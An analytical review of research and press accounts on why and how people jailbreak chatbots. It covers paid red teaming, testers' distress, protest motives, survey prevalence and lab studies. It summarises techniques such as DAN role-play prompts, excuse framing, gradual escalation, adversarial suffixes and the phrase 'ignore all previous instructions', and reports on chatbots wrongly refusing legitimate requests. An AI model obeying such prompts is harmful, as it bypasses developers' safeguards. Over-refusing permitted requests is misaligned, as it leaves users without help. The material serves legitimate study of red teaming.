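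Some companies recruit directly from their users. A contractor interviewed for *Organization Matters*, the study of 17 people in and around red teaming in China, said that his company seeks out particularly aggressive users, whom it calls "high-quality users", and places them among its professional red teamers to be disruptive. His account is the clearest evidence in these interviews that employers value disruptive behaviour itself, regardless of a person's training.

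Paid work can be much narrower than the hobby. One participant at a social media company worked on a team whose members each watched for an assigned set of keywords and discussed nothing else. Another tester received a government list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. Unlike P10, these testers never have to search for something worth trying, but they also can't investigate a suspected harm outside their list.

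Employees may also face pressure not to succeed too well. In *Organization Matters*, most red teams came in only after developers had built the product, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that they should let the defenders win. Another team broke into a weather prediction system so thoroughly that managers ordered the team to stop. Unlike hobbyists, who can post an embarrassing flaw and be praised for it, employees have to report it to people who may not want to hear about it.

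Turning professional doesn't always raise a jailbreaker's standing. In one project, the whole red team was four part-time interns. The study covers only China, and five of its 17 participants were university researchers, who generally had more freedom, so conditions elsewhere may be better.

Latent Space reports that Pliny and John V refused some corporate contracts and that Pliny sat out a $30,000 Anthropic bounty because they wanted the attack data made public. These refusals fit their stated principles, but turning down money is easier for people who already have a reputation and other contracts, and doing so publicly probably adds to that reputation. The principle and the benefit may both be real, and the interviews don't give enough evidence to separate them.

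### The emotional cost

Press interviews with hobbyists contain very little about distress, perhaps because journalists seldom ask. VentureBeat asked Pliny about money, the law, ethics and his favourite jailbreaks, but not about how the work affected him. Pero asked the 16-year-old about a moral problem rather than about distress. P04's experience with the counselling model, in the older interviews, suggests that journalists might have heard about distress if they had asked.

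The reason to expect emotional harm comes from research on people who test models for an employer or a study. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red teaming carries its own mental health risks because testers have to interact with a model to bring out the harmful material. The paper compares testers to actors because they play someone malicious, and to mental health professionals because they may have to come to terms with their own part in a possible harm. It also compares them to conflict photographers, who document terrible things, and to content moderators, who look at one after another. People who jailbreak for fun do several of these things too, but the comparison can only suggest where to look for harm, since it doesn't measure any.

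Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the psychological effects of red-teaming in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 South Koreans from universities outside Seoul, whose students and graduates are widely stereotyped as inferior. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce that stereotype, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after. The participants made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful.

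| Measure | Change after the task | Size of change (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

Cohen's d here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. A value of about 1 is large. The fall in group esteem only just reached statistical significance, so it is the least certain of the four changes.

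In the interviews, participants described both pride and pain after successful attacks, which explains how they could feel much worse without feeling less good. One was hurt by what she read and sad about her situation, but proud of having achieved "a complete attack". Another said she had succeeded so well that it made her angry. Some found the chatbot's bluntness funny until its answers became more realistic and started to resemble things people had said to them.

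Failure could be a relief, as it was for one participant who agreed with the chatbot's refusal to insult her group. It was worse for P2, whose attacks all failed, because he kept drawing on his own experiences to persuade the model that he was inferior and felt ashamed of doing so. Writing the prompts can evidently hurt a jailbreaker, as can reading the replies.

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from thinking about discrimination for 45 minutes rather than from using the chatbot. They also chose participants who had already suffered from the stereotype. Most hobbyists attack something less personal. P13, for example, got Tom Bombadil and Drax to hug, which carried no risk of this kind of distress. The results apply much better to hobbyists who try to extract slurs about their own group.

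Fourteen of the 20 participants said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop, even though average distress had risen sharply. Wanting to continue is therefore poor evidence that someone is fine, which is relevant to almost anyone with an absorbing hobby. The hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed could spend a whole afternoon on one attack.

Paid testers also face repetition. Participants in *Organization Matters* found images and video especially hard, and one compared long labelling sessions to being in psychological experiments. Another red teamer felt partly responsible for the mental harm to colleagues. A woman at an e-commerce company said that men who were uncomfortable testing for AI-generated pornography had left or moved to other work. Managers gradually gave the job to women, she said, because they thought women were less likely to quit. The evidence for this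 shift is mostly her account of one workplace.

### What support hobbyists lack

A counselling psychologist helped design the safeguards for the South Korean participants, and the researchers turned away seven applicants whose answers suggested that taking part might revive an old trauma. They watched for distress during the session, let people stop at any time with full pay, and offered a guided breathing exercise afterwards. Each session ended with an interview and a debriefing, and free counselling was available for a week. Five participants still reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, although nobody reported lasting distress.

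A hobbyist at home has none of these protections. Nobody screens them or watches over them if a funny conversation turns nasty late at night. Friends on a Discord server may help, but they may also want to see more screenshots.

Paid work doesn't reliably protect testers from the emotional cost. Most companies in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Colleagues supported each other informally or just endured the distress. Hobbyists, unlike employees, can drop an upsetting subject without asking a manager, but this helps only if they notice that it is upsetting them. Someone with Pliny's persistence and 40,000 people in his server may also find it hard to stop.

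*When Testing AI Tests Us* bases its case for protecting red teamers partly on legal precedents and labour movements concerned with workplace safety. Hobbyists have no workplace, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to them. A developer that welcomes free testing still benefits from their efforts, so it seems reasonable to expect something in return, such as a clear warning and a contact for anyone who comes across something disturbing.

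It is less clear which protections would help. Kim and colleagues gave every participant the same ones and had them fill in the last questionnaire before the breathing exercise, so the results can't show whether the exercise or the debriefing made anyone feel better.

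## Jailbreaking as protest: what the evidence shows

Some jailbreakers describe their hobby as a political act, and several scholars describe it that way without having asked them. The activism in question can be at least three different things:

- Exposing overconfidence: someone breaks a chatbot's safeguards in public so that people stop believing the company has its model under control.
- Resisting limits: someone objects to a company deciding what users may read or write, and gets around the restrictions on principle.
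- Unmasking propaganda accounts: someone on social media tricks a suspected bot into revealing that a language model writes its posts.

People who jailbreak a chatbot to expose overconfidence and people who do it to resist limits may post the same screenshot but want opposite things from the company. P10, who wanted to undermine Sam Altman's confidence, feared that more powerful AI might kill everyone, so he had reason to want better control, whereas an opponent of censorship wants less control. Readers can't tell from the screenshot alone which protest the person was making, or whether it was a protest at all.

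### What campaigners say about control

Soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023, Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia* quoted two students. One of them, Alex Albert, who ran JailbreakChat, asked, "Why does OpenAI get to determine what the model can and can't say?" If the company did decide, he wanted it to be specific about its values and let the public comment on them. GPT-4's swearing bothered him less than the prospect that companies would choose later models' values in private. He objected to who sets the limits, and he could have accepted strict ones that the public had helped to write.

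The other student, Vaibhav Kumar, jailbroke GPT-4 within two days of its release by hiding his request in a piece of code. He wanted OpenAI to do more safety work, with a larger and more diverse red team, a bounty programme and warnings for parents. When he found that his attack drew out hate speech against minorities less easily than before, he said, "that is great, work has been done". His reaction is good evidence that he sincerely wanted more safety work, because someone who only wanted to beat OpenAI would have been less pleased.

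Vice wrote that these jailbreakers "see themselves as fighting back", but that phrase and the "dystopia" in the headline are the magazine's words, and the students' own are milder. Albert also told Metz that spring that jailbreaking felt like reaching the next level of a video game. Both motives may be real, and which one readers hear about depends on the article.

SessionGloomy, who wrote DAN Heavy, made the clearest complaint about censorship, giving it to Pero as one of several reasons. Inie and colleagues list "censorship" and "unwanted safety" among the tags for their 28 interviews, so both topics must have come up. But they left both tags uncategorised and reported neither as a motive. The tags also don't show who raised the topics or what those people thought of them. P09 hoped to help set best practices where few existed, which sounds more like volunteering than protest.

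### Freeing the model

Pliny talks about "liberating" AI, and in his interview with VentureBeat he meant freeing both the users and the model. Users would gain freedom of information and useful things such as medical and financial analysis. He hoped that removing the model's "chains" would also make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. He said his Discord community ultimately aimed to bring about a benevolent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

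Pliny doesn't spell it out, but there is an argument here that if AI systems may one day have feelings and power, people would be wise not to start by keeping them captive. But this argument supports jailbreaking only if jailbreaking a model treats it well, and it is hard to see why it would. A jailbreak gets the model to follow the user's orders instead of the developer's, and gives it no more choice than it had before.

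Jailbreak prompts often claim to free the chatbot while requiring it to obey the user. Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, points out that the liberated character must obey immediately, and so falls "from one slavery to another". At least one prompt includes the justification that such a powerful AI loses nothing by satisfying human whims. Some versions of DAN are even harder to reconcile with the idea of a rescue, because they threaten the character. They give it a stock of points, deduct some whenever it refuses, and warn that it will cease to exist when they run out.

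Pliny also defended jailbreaking as the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching them. This seems to conflict with his opposition to guardrails, unless he wants a few dangerous flaws fixed and every other restriction lifted. He didn't say where he would draw the line. His ideology seems sincere, but his strong dislike of being told no probably also motivates him.

### Jailbreaks as deliberate stupidity

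Keturakis, who works at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, reads jailbreaks as creative resistance to algorithms. His term "artificial stupidity" means pretending not to know what a thing is for in order to find another use for it. One of his examples is the artist Micheál O'Connell, who goes through a shop's self-checkout without buying anything and gets a receipt to prove it. A jailbreaker likewise uses a chatbot in a way its maker didn't intend. Keturakis thinks this gives people back the right to be unpredictable.

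Keturakis did a close reading of prompts that he picked from two public collections because they vividly illustrated some narrative feature. He found that nearly all the elaborate ones follow the same plan. The writer contrasts the chatbot's restricted self with a freer one, argues about which is good, sets rules for how the free self must behave and explains when to switch back. In one prompt, a model called Khajiit was free and helped everybody until OpenAI restricted it, and now it must be freed again. The story moves quickly to its consequences and appeals to emotion, which reminds Keturakis of conspiracy theories.

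Keturakis himself offers a more practical explanation than protest for Khajiit's story. He suggests that stories of rebellion work well on models because models imitate human writing, which is full of such stories. If he is right, the story shows what its writer thought would work on ChatGPT, but not necessarily what the writer believed, just as P13 got instructions for raising the dead without wanting to use them.

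Keturakis is guessing about intentions here too when he says the writer deliberately chose the name Khajiit, from the *Elder Scrolls* video games, because the internet holds so much text about it. A fan of the games might simply have liked the name, and asking the writer could have settled the matter. Keturakis also reports that a prompt built on this plan got ChatGPT to describe a virus that would make mice turn people into pencils, but he doesn't mention whether ChatGPT had refused a plain request for the same thing. Without that refusal, which Willison's game required, it's hard to tell whether the prompt bypassed any restriction.

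Keturakis also says that the largest group of jailbreak users do it for fun. He can still see them as resisting because his definition of artificial stupidity covers any practice that uses things outside their original purpose. That definition includes every jailbreaker, so it can't be used to tell protesters from people who do it for fun. He warns that jailbreaks can do a lot of harm, and suggests borrowing from the ethics of hypnosis, where the patient is supposed to benefit rather than the hypnotist. For AI, he puts society in the patient's place.

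### Counter-conduct

*Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation from the University of Warwick, gives a more openly political reading of about 500 prompts and policy documents. It uses the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of "counter-conduct", which means resisting a form of control from within, using its own tools, without trying to overthrow it. For example, developers train chatbots to follow instructions and play roles, and a jailbreaker uses that training by instructing the chatbot to play a role that breaks the rules.

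The original DAN prompt best fits the idea of jailbreaking as protest. The student calls its approach "ironic obedience" because the user orders the model to be disobedient. DAN's points system also copies the rewards and penalties of the developer's training and puts the user in charge of them. One version mocks OpenAI as an annoying mosquito. SessionGloomy's interview partly supports this reading, since he wrote a version of DAN and complained about censorship. But he also wanted entertainment and a reputation, which nobody could have learned from his prompt.

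The dissertation's next case is a string of near-gibberish that makes several models stop refusing when someone adds it to a forbidden request. Academic researchers found it in 2023 with a computer search for characters that had this effect. The student counts this as resistance too. By that standard, any attack that works is resistance, so the term doesn't help explain why people jailbreak as a hobby.

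The dates in the last case conflict. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. According to the student, OpenAI began citing it in safety documents that year, and jailbreakers then started quoting it to chatbots as a kind of permission. But the student credits these prompts to the public data behind *Do Anything Now*, and the exports listed in the dissertation date from May and December 2023. The only example is a sentence fragment, which the student attributes to the Act and OpenAI's document, not to any user. Such prompts may well exist, but the dissertation doesn't establish that anyone wrote one.

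A defender could reasonably reply that counter-conduct describes how an act relates to power, whatever the person was thinking. The student's observation that published safety rules can help jailbreakers, for instance, doesn't depend on anyone's motive. But on this interpretation the dissertation offers no evidence that people jailbreak *in order to* protest. The best support for the theory comes from an interview in which Albert demanded that the public help choose a model's values, which is very close to what the student calls "being governed differently". The student doesn't suggest interviews as a way to extend the research, though, only more data, quantitative measures and other languages.

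### Asking a bot for a cupcake recipe

Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, describe jailbreaking suspected bots on social media as a non-violent way to calm a conflict, because it changes how people interpret the bots' posts without silencing anyone. Language models let propagandists post cheaply and in bulk, and readers tend to mistake a large number of posts for a large number of people who agree. Platforms are slow to remove propaganda accounts, so a user replies to a suspected bot, tells it to ignore its previous instructions and asks for something silly, such as a cupcake recipe. If the account posts one, everyone can see that a machine has been writing its posts.

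Strictly speaking, this is prompt injection, not jailbreaking, because no developer trained its model to refuse cupcake recipes. The people who do it also don't have to be hobbyist jailbreakers, since they can copy the phrase from someone else's post.

They are responding to a real problem. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the US Justice Department had linked nearly a thousand fake profiles on X to a Russian campaign. One profile, supposedly belonging to a Minneapolis resident, posted videos of Vladimir Putin justifying Russia's actions in Ukraine.

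There is much less evidence that the trick helps. The main example in the paper by Day and colleagues is a widely shared screenshot, which they label unverified, of a pro-Russian account giving out a cupcake recipe. NBC News Clone's *Hunting for AI bots?*, a reposted news story, has a better example. Toby Muresianu, a communications manager in Los Angeles, was posting about politics on X when he became suspicious of an account. He tried the phrase, which he had seen online, and asked for a poem about tangerines. To his surprise, he got one. A person could have written the poem as a joke, but a bot seems more likely. Even so, the poem doesn't show who was running the account or why.

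A hoax from June 2024 shows why that gap matters. An X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian-speaking user who had told ChatGPT to argue for Donald Trump and then run out of credit. The Daily Dot covered the post, and one X user joked that Russia's security service had forgotten to pay its AI bill. OpenAI later investigated what appears to be the same post and concluded that its models could not have produced the message. The account had used them to write some earlier comments, apparently to bait people into arguments, and was probably run from the United States rather than Russia.

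Day and colleagues say that a wrong guess does no harm because a human will just be confused by the request, but they are considering only tests that fail to expose anything. A test that seems to succeed can do more damage, since blaming a foreign government for an American prank is unlikely to calm a conflict. The phrase has also become an all-purpose insult, according to the NBC News Clone story, and the people it is aimed at may not find it peaceful.

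The researchers acknowledge the opposite error, in which a bot resists the trick and people conclude that it is human. This has probably become more likely, because OpenAI now trains models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. Tricks such as asking for a cupcake recipe are also useless against propaganda that doesn't reply. Brandt's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes a supposed institute, apparently at the centre of a Russian operation, whose website listed experts who had never heard of it.

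Muresianu wanted to check a suspicion, which is a civic-minded motive but a more modest one than building peace. Others were probably just annoyed or amused. By May 2024, Know Your Meme's *Why Are Twitter / X Users Trying To Bait Bots* had explained the phrase as a way to bait bots on a site full of explicit spam. Day and colleagues don't claim to know what these users think, and they call for research on the users' experiences.

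### How much of the motive is on record

When asked, four jailbreakers gave reasons that clearly amount to protest. P10 wanted to expose overconfidence, SessionGloomy objected to censorship, Albert wanted the public to have a say in the rules, and Pliny wanted to free the model and its users. Kumar is a borderline case, because he mostly asked OpenAI to do its job better. Albert, SessionGloomy and Pliny also talked about games, reputation or winning, so protest was only part of their explanation.

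These interviews establish that protest is a real motive for some jailbreakers, but not how common it is, because journalists look for people with something to say and a political cause makes a better story than passing the time. Inie and colleagues questioned many more people and did not report resisting censorship as a motive.

The scholars themselves make the broader claims that jailbreakers are defending human creativity against algorithms, practising counter-conduct or building peace. These claims could be true of jailbreakers who don't know the terms, but establishing that would require asking them what they were trying to do. This may still be possible for some of the prompts, since *Do Anything Now* traced most of its prompts to particular accounts. The most useful question would be whether the writer of a liberation story believed it or had just noticed that it worked.

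## A user survey and a laboratory study: how common jailbreaking is and how beginners do it

Interviewers and journalists mostly talk to people already known for jailbreaking. A UK survey and an experiment with 92 participants also covered ordinary users, many of whom would never post a jailbreak on Reddit.

### How many people have tried it

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, by Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert, reports a survey from June and July 2024. The researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to screen 3,270 UK adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and Grosse and Ebert invited these people to fill in a longer questionnaire. After removing those who rushed or failed a quality check, they had 906 respondents.

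The questions avoided the word "jailbreak", since people may do it without knowing the term. Respondents first said whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them an answer or a task. Those who said yes then had to say whether they had ever "tried to make your CA output something it intentionally refused to at first". (CA stands for conversational agent, meaning a chatbot.)

Of the 351 people who had noticed a refusal, 231 said they had tried to get past it. That is 28% of the 834 people whose answers appear in the results, or 25% of all 906 respondents. Grosse and Ebert don't explain why the other 72 are missing. If the respondents resemble weekly users in general, roughly one in eleven UK adults, or several million people, had tried it by the summer of 2024. *Do Anything Now* found only 803 accounts sharing jailbreaks in a whole year, so almost everyone who tries to get around a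 refusal either doesn't post the result or posts it where researchers don't look.

Most of these people are probably not hobbyists. The possible answers were "Yes, frequently", "Yes, once", "No, never" and "I am not sure", which left no good option for someone who had tried it three times. The 117 people who chose "frequently" are the most likely to be hobbyists, but some of them may have done it at work, because the question covered both work and free time. The survey also counted failed attempts.

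About two thirds of the people who noticed a refusal tried to get past it, so how many people try this depends heavily on how often chatbots refuse. OpenAI has since trained its models to give partial answers where they once refused outright. Changes like this could lower the number even if users are just as willing to get past a refusal.

Chat logs provide another estimate. The software that Creo and colleagues used flagged 110,229 of their 2.2 million conversations, or about 5%, as jailbreak attempts. This figure isn't comparable because it is a share of conversations, not people, and toxic language is a poor sign of a jailbreak attempt.

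### Who had tried it

Men in the sample were about twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking, though Grosse and Ebert write only that "slightly more men" do it. Of the 520 men, 168 had tried it (32%), compared with 60 of the 380 women (16%). Women made up 26% of the people who had tried it, while only four of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed (14%) were not men. The interviews probably overrepresent men, perhaps because men are more likely to post about jailbreaking.

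Younger people were slightly more likely to have tried jailbreaking, but the difference between age groups wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The newest and longest-standing chatbot users were more likely to have tried it than those in between. Newcomers may still be testing what a chatbot will do, while long-standing users have had more time to run into a refusal. People who rated themselves as good with chatbots were also more likely to have tried it.

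A single statistical model combining these characteristics couldn't predict who had jailbroken a chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with a twofold gap between men and women. The researchers don't publish the model's details, so the simple counts are easier to trust.

### The people who wanted the answer

Respondents who had tried to get past a refusal could tick any of three motives or write in another.

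| Motive | People | Share of all 906 respondents | Share of the 231 who had tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring capabilities or boundaries | 129 | 14.2% | 56% |
| Fun or entertainment | 121 | 13.4% | 52% |
| Getting the information they wanted | 120 | 13.2% | 52% |

Grosse and Ebert report each motive only as a share of all respondents, which makes it look rarer than it was among people who had tried jailbreaking. The motives also overlapped, with 65 people ticking two and 38 ticking all three. According to the paper, another 191 people had a single motive, but the totals allow for only 126. The paper's figure seems to include the 65 people who ticked two.

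The interviewees also gave fun and exploration as motives. About half of the jailbreakers in the survey said they wanted the refused information, but Inie and colleagues rarely report that motive. Their interviewees asked for forbidden information, such as a recipe for methamphetamine, as a game or a test.

One possible reason is that the studies recruited different people. Inie and colleagues looked for people who discussed jailbreaks in public, and someone who just wants an answer has no reason to post a screenshot of it. In the UK survey, looking things up was also the main reason people used chatbots in their free time. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten US adults search for information with chatbots, while a quarter or less use them for fun. Refusals are therefore more likely to affect people looking for information than people using chatbots for fun.

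In the survey, people's motives varied neither with how good they said they were with chatbots nor with how long they had used them. This only rules out the idea that motives change with ordinary experience. Enthusiasts may still care less about the information, because feeling comfortable with a chatbot is very different from being a well-known jailbreaker on Twitter. Gender doesn't explain the contrast with enthusiasts either. Men ticked information slightly less often than the other two motives, but about half of the men who had tried jailbreaking still ticked it.

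Anonymity is a weaker explanation. The survey was anonymous, while interviewees might have been embarrassed to tell a stranger on a video call that they wanted a forbidden answer. But they admitted to wanting attention, which isn't flattering either. The survey's option, "To obtain desired information", also reveals little, since it covers both a recipe for explosives and a question about a film plot.

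The survey's broad question probably matters more. It counted anyone who had tried again after a refusal, including people who thought the chatbot had made a mistake. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. Another wrote that the chatbot had misread the request and "I was doing nothing wrong". Some may not have met a real refusal, since 47 people said they had noticed the refusal because the chatbot gave an error.

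Mistaken refusals seem to be common. In a smaller survey with 95 valid responses, reported in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), 66.3% said a chatbot had refused a request they considered legitimate. People who reword such a request nearly always want the answer. Inie and colleagues' interviewees were unlikely to bring up innocent requests, such as a question about a novel, because the researchers had told them the study was about generating undesirable outputs.

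The list of motives also limited what the survey could find. It had no option for social credit, paid work, protest or concern about AI, and only two people wrote in a reason of their own. The researchers had planned to offer only fun and information as options. They added a third, exploring boundaries, after people testing the questionnaire suggested it, and it became the most popular answer. A longer list might have revealed more of the interviewees' motives.

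The contrast is therefore real, but probably arises because the survey found many people who occasionally want an answer badly enough to argue with a chatbot, while the interviews found a few who enjoy the argument. It doesn't show that hobbyists hid a practical motive from their interviewers. Asking the survey's respondents for an example of what they had tried to get would do much to settle whether this explanation is right.

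### Ninety-two people and a fake news story

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) watched how people tried to get past refusals, which the survey didn't cover. They recruited 92 participants through social media and word of mouth. All had used ChatGPT before, most were aged 18 to 25, and none were over 45.

Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers called those who answered 1 to 5 novices and those who answered 6 to 10 experts, and made sure there were 46 of each. "Expert" overstates the second group's self-rated knowledge, since few participants rated themselves 8 or above. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and the other half had to write theirs without any language model.

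The researchers asked every participant to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They chose this task because Chinese police had arrested a man for allegedly using ChatGPT to produce fake news. They explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and they received a $15 gift card at the end.

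Human annotators scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. Yu and colleagues looked at each participant's best score and total score, and experts did better on both. Experts were more likely to reach a best score of 2 or 3, while some novices got only refusals. The paper presents these results in charts without percentages, so it's hard to say how big the gap was. The total also rises when people carry on after a success, so it may reflect patience as much as skill.

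Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to the best scores. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that people can jailbreak a model without it, and the unaided groups' results support that reading. But with 46 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The task was also one of the easier ones the researchers could have set. In the same paper, they tested existing jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Depending on the type of prompt, the models failed to refuse requests for misinformation 31% to 40% of the time, but requests for sexual content only 4% to 16% of the time. The novices' successes are good evidence that beginners could jailbreak a 2023 chatbot, but many more of them might have failed with a harder request.

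### What the experts copied and the novices reinvented

Working separately, the researchers read all the attempts and labelled the strategies they saw, then compared notes until they agreed on a list. They grouped the strategies under three themes: asking directly, using something like an existing jailbreak, and getting an AI to help.

Most novices (39 of 46) and 11 of the experts began by asking directly for the fake story, which never worked. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but these never worked either. The novices learned from these failures that asking directly doesn't work, which most of the experts already knew.

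Forty-one of the 46 experts (89%, though the paper gives 95.3%) imitated known jailbreaks to some degree. They often reused key phrases and even character names, such as DAN. This suggests that at least part of the experts' advantage came from remembering other people's prompts, a different kind of expertise from the intuition Pliny and P14 described.

Some novices came up with similar strategies on their own, including role play and harmless-sounding excuses. Their prompts were more varied than the experts', possibly because they had no famous example in mind. Some also presented the fake story as a way of protecting someone, a type of excuse the researchers hadn't seen in their collection of 448 existing jailbreaks. One participant claimed to be under threat, and another claimed to need practice at telling real news from fake. Everyone who used this approach got at least one detailed answer,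 but the paper doesn't report how many people tried it.

The novices may not have come up with excuses and stories entirely by themselves. They had used ChatGPT, many had probably seen jailbreaks in the news, and anyone who rated their knowledge at 5 presumably had some. But people also use excuses and stories on each other when they want a rule bent, so it isn't surprising that beginners thought of them.

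Nine of the participants who could use ChatGPT found that asking it to write the whole jailbreak didn't work. Asking for a harmless-looking part, such as a list of possible excuses, did work. One participant had one chatbot write prompts for another and passed messages between them, telling the first chatbot it was a word game.

Yu and colleagues then automated this approach. Their software rewrote 766 of the participants' failed attempts up to 100 times each, and 729 eventually worked on GPT-3.5.

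### What a set task leaves out

An assigned task can show what people are able to do, but not why they would do it in their free time. The researchers chose the goal, paid the participants and recorded what they typed, whereas hobbyists choose their own goals. Someone who stopped after two attempts may have been bored by fake news, and might have spent hours on a subject they liked.

The experiment also barred participants from communicating, so nobody could improve a stranger's prompt or show off a result. The researchers needed this rule to see what each person could do alone, but novices in a real community may use less varied approaches. A beginner on Reddit would probably find DAN within minutes and start from there, as the experts did.

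Participants also had to start a new conversation for each attempt, so that earlier messages wouldn't influence later ones. This largely ruled out the slow escalation that P24 had used to get his paper-clip plan. One suggestion in the survey afterwards was to move gradually from a harmless request to the real one. Yu and colleagues tried this briefly, but the model stopped complying halfway through.

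In the same survey, 33 of the 92 said they were astonished that a seemingly secure chatbot could be manipulated. Regular members of a jailbreaking forum would hardly have been surprised, so the experiment is better read as a study of how people start jailbreaking than of how hobbyists work.

### Later studies

Newer research supports parts of this picture, but it used different tasks, and its evidence is weaker than its publicity suggests. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* describes a contest the university held in autumn 2023, in which 52 students and staff submitted 75 prompts that had produced biased answers. In *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2025) adapted 66 of these prompts and ran them on several later models, including GPT-4o-mini. The bias reappeared for 53 of the prompts. Interviews with nine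 participants revealed familiar strategies, such as role play, hypothetical scenarios and claiming a research purpose.

The headline overstates the study's findings. Guo and colleagues compared the participants' strategies with those that experts had published, but did not have beginners and experts compete. Many of the prompts weren't jailbreaks in the usual sense, because they didn't request anything a model would normally refuse. One gave the model a sentence about a doctor and a nurse and asked who was late, to see whether it would assume that the doctor was a man. The contest shows that ordinary users can find lasting flaws in a model, but not that they can get past its safeguards.

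Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues came closer to repeating the experiment in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025). They gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours to attack Minerva, a small Italian language model. The tasks ranged from drawing out gender bias to getting the model to reveal a hidden word. About 14% of the conversations succeeded (185 of 1,364). Direct requests without any trick again did poorly, working in about 6% of conversations (7 of 110).

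The students used much the same methods as the earlier participants. About half of the conversations used role play or fiction, and 36 of the 48 students gave a harmless-sounding purpose for a request at least once. They also copied versions of DAN, by then more than two years old, which succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations. Gradual escalation worked in 12 of the 36 conversations where students used it alone, much better than in Yu and colleagues' brief test.

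Giarrusso and colleagues didn't compare novices with experts, and students on a master's course in AI and robotics aren't typical beginners. Minerva is also far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots, and its developers are at the same university as the students. The strategies people try seem to have changed little since 2023, but a success rate against Minerva is a poor guide to how a beginner would do against a leading chatbot in 2026.

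## Games, contests and bounties: how play and persistence affect what is found

Yu and colleagues told all 92 participants what output to get from ChatGPT. Hobbyists can change their target partway through or start without one, and they decide for themselves when to stop. Contests and bounties fall in between, because the organisers choose the target but participants decide how long to keep trying.

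### Losing an hour

The amateurs whom Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly said an attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, but these estimates are probably rough, since people lose track of time when they are absorbed in something. P07, for instance, could spend an hour or two in a trance on "something I didn't even really mean to be trying out". P13's failed attempt at a fight scene also led to something unplanned, ending in hugs that P13 liked better.

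In open-ended play like this, the player has no fixed objective, or is happy to abandon one, and decides afterwards whether the result was worth having. In a game, the player knows the objective beforehand and can fail to reach it, as P13 would have done if the objective had been to get the fight scene.

Inie and colleagues think games can help people get started, which makes sense because a beginner with a blank chat window may not know what to try. An objective also lets people compare scores and lets a company pay for results. But someone concentrating on the objective has less reason to examine an odd reply that doesn't help them reach it.

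### What fifty attempts can show

Suppose a jailbreak works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, meaning that earlier ones don't affect later ones. Each attempt fails with probability 0.98, so 50 attempts all fail with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, ten attempts give about an 18% chance of at least one success, and 150 give about 95%. At a minute per attempt, 150 attempts take two and a half hours, so someone with a poor method and a free afternoon will probably get a success to screenshot.

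That screenshot is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anyone who types the same prompt once has only a 2% chance of seeing the result, and most people would never type it. The jailbreaker also can't work out the 2% rate from one success. If the first success comes on the 50th attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 7%. Calculating that interval requires a count of the failures, and most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no organised records.

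Sharing adds another distortion. If 100 people each make 50 attempts, about 64 will have a success to post, and the other 36 will probably post nothing. We should therefore expect a forum full of successes even when the method almost always fails.

A rare success can still do damage, such as when a model leaks private information after many attempts. A low success rate is therefore reassuring only about harms that people would encounter by accident.

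### Why real attempts are not independent

A wording that fails once tends to fail again for the same reason. Suppose half of all wordings never work and the other half work 4% of the time. The average is still 2%, but someone who repeats one wording 50 times now has only about a 44% chance of success, because half the time they have picked one that never works. Using a new wording for every attempt brings the chance back to 64%, so people who get bored and try something else have an advantage.

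People also learn as they go. A jailbreaker who adjusts each prompt based on the last reply, which Inie and colleagues describe as reflection-in-action, may start with a 2% chance of success and end with a much better one. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a speaker from Gray Swan, a security company that runs attack contests, warns that testing with attacks that don't adapt can give "a false sense of security".

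Developers can lower the odds of success. If a company closes an account after ten failed attempts, the chance in the original example falls from 64% to 18%. A determined person can open more accounts, but they would need five to get all 50 attempts. The company can also study the attempts it has flagged and block the method, so that the 40th attempt is harder than the first. These measures probably catch playful people as often as malicious ones, since their blocked requests look much the same in a log.

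### An arcade cabinet and a fixed phrase

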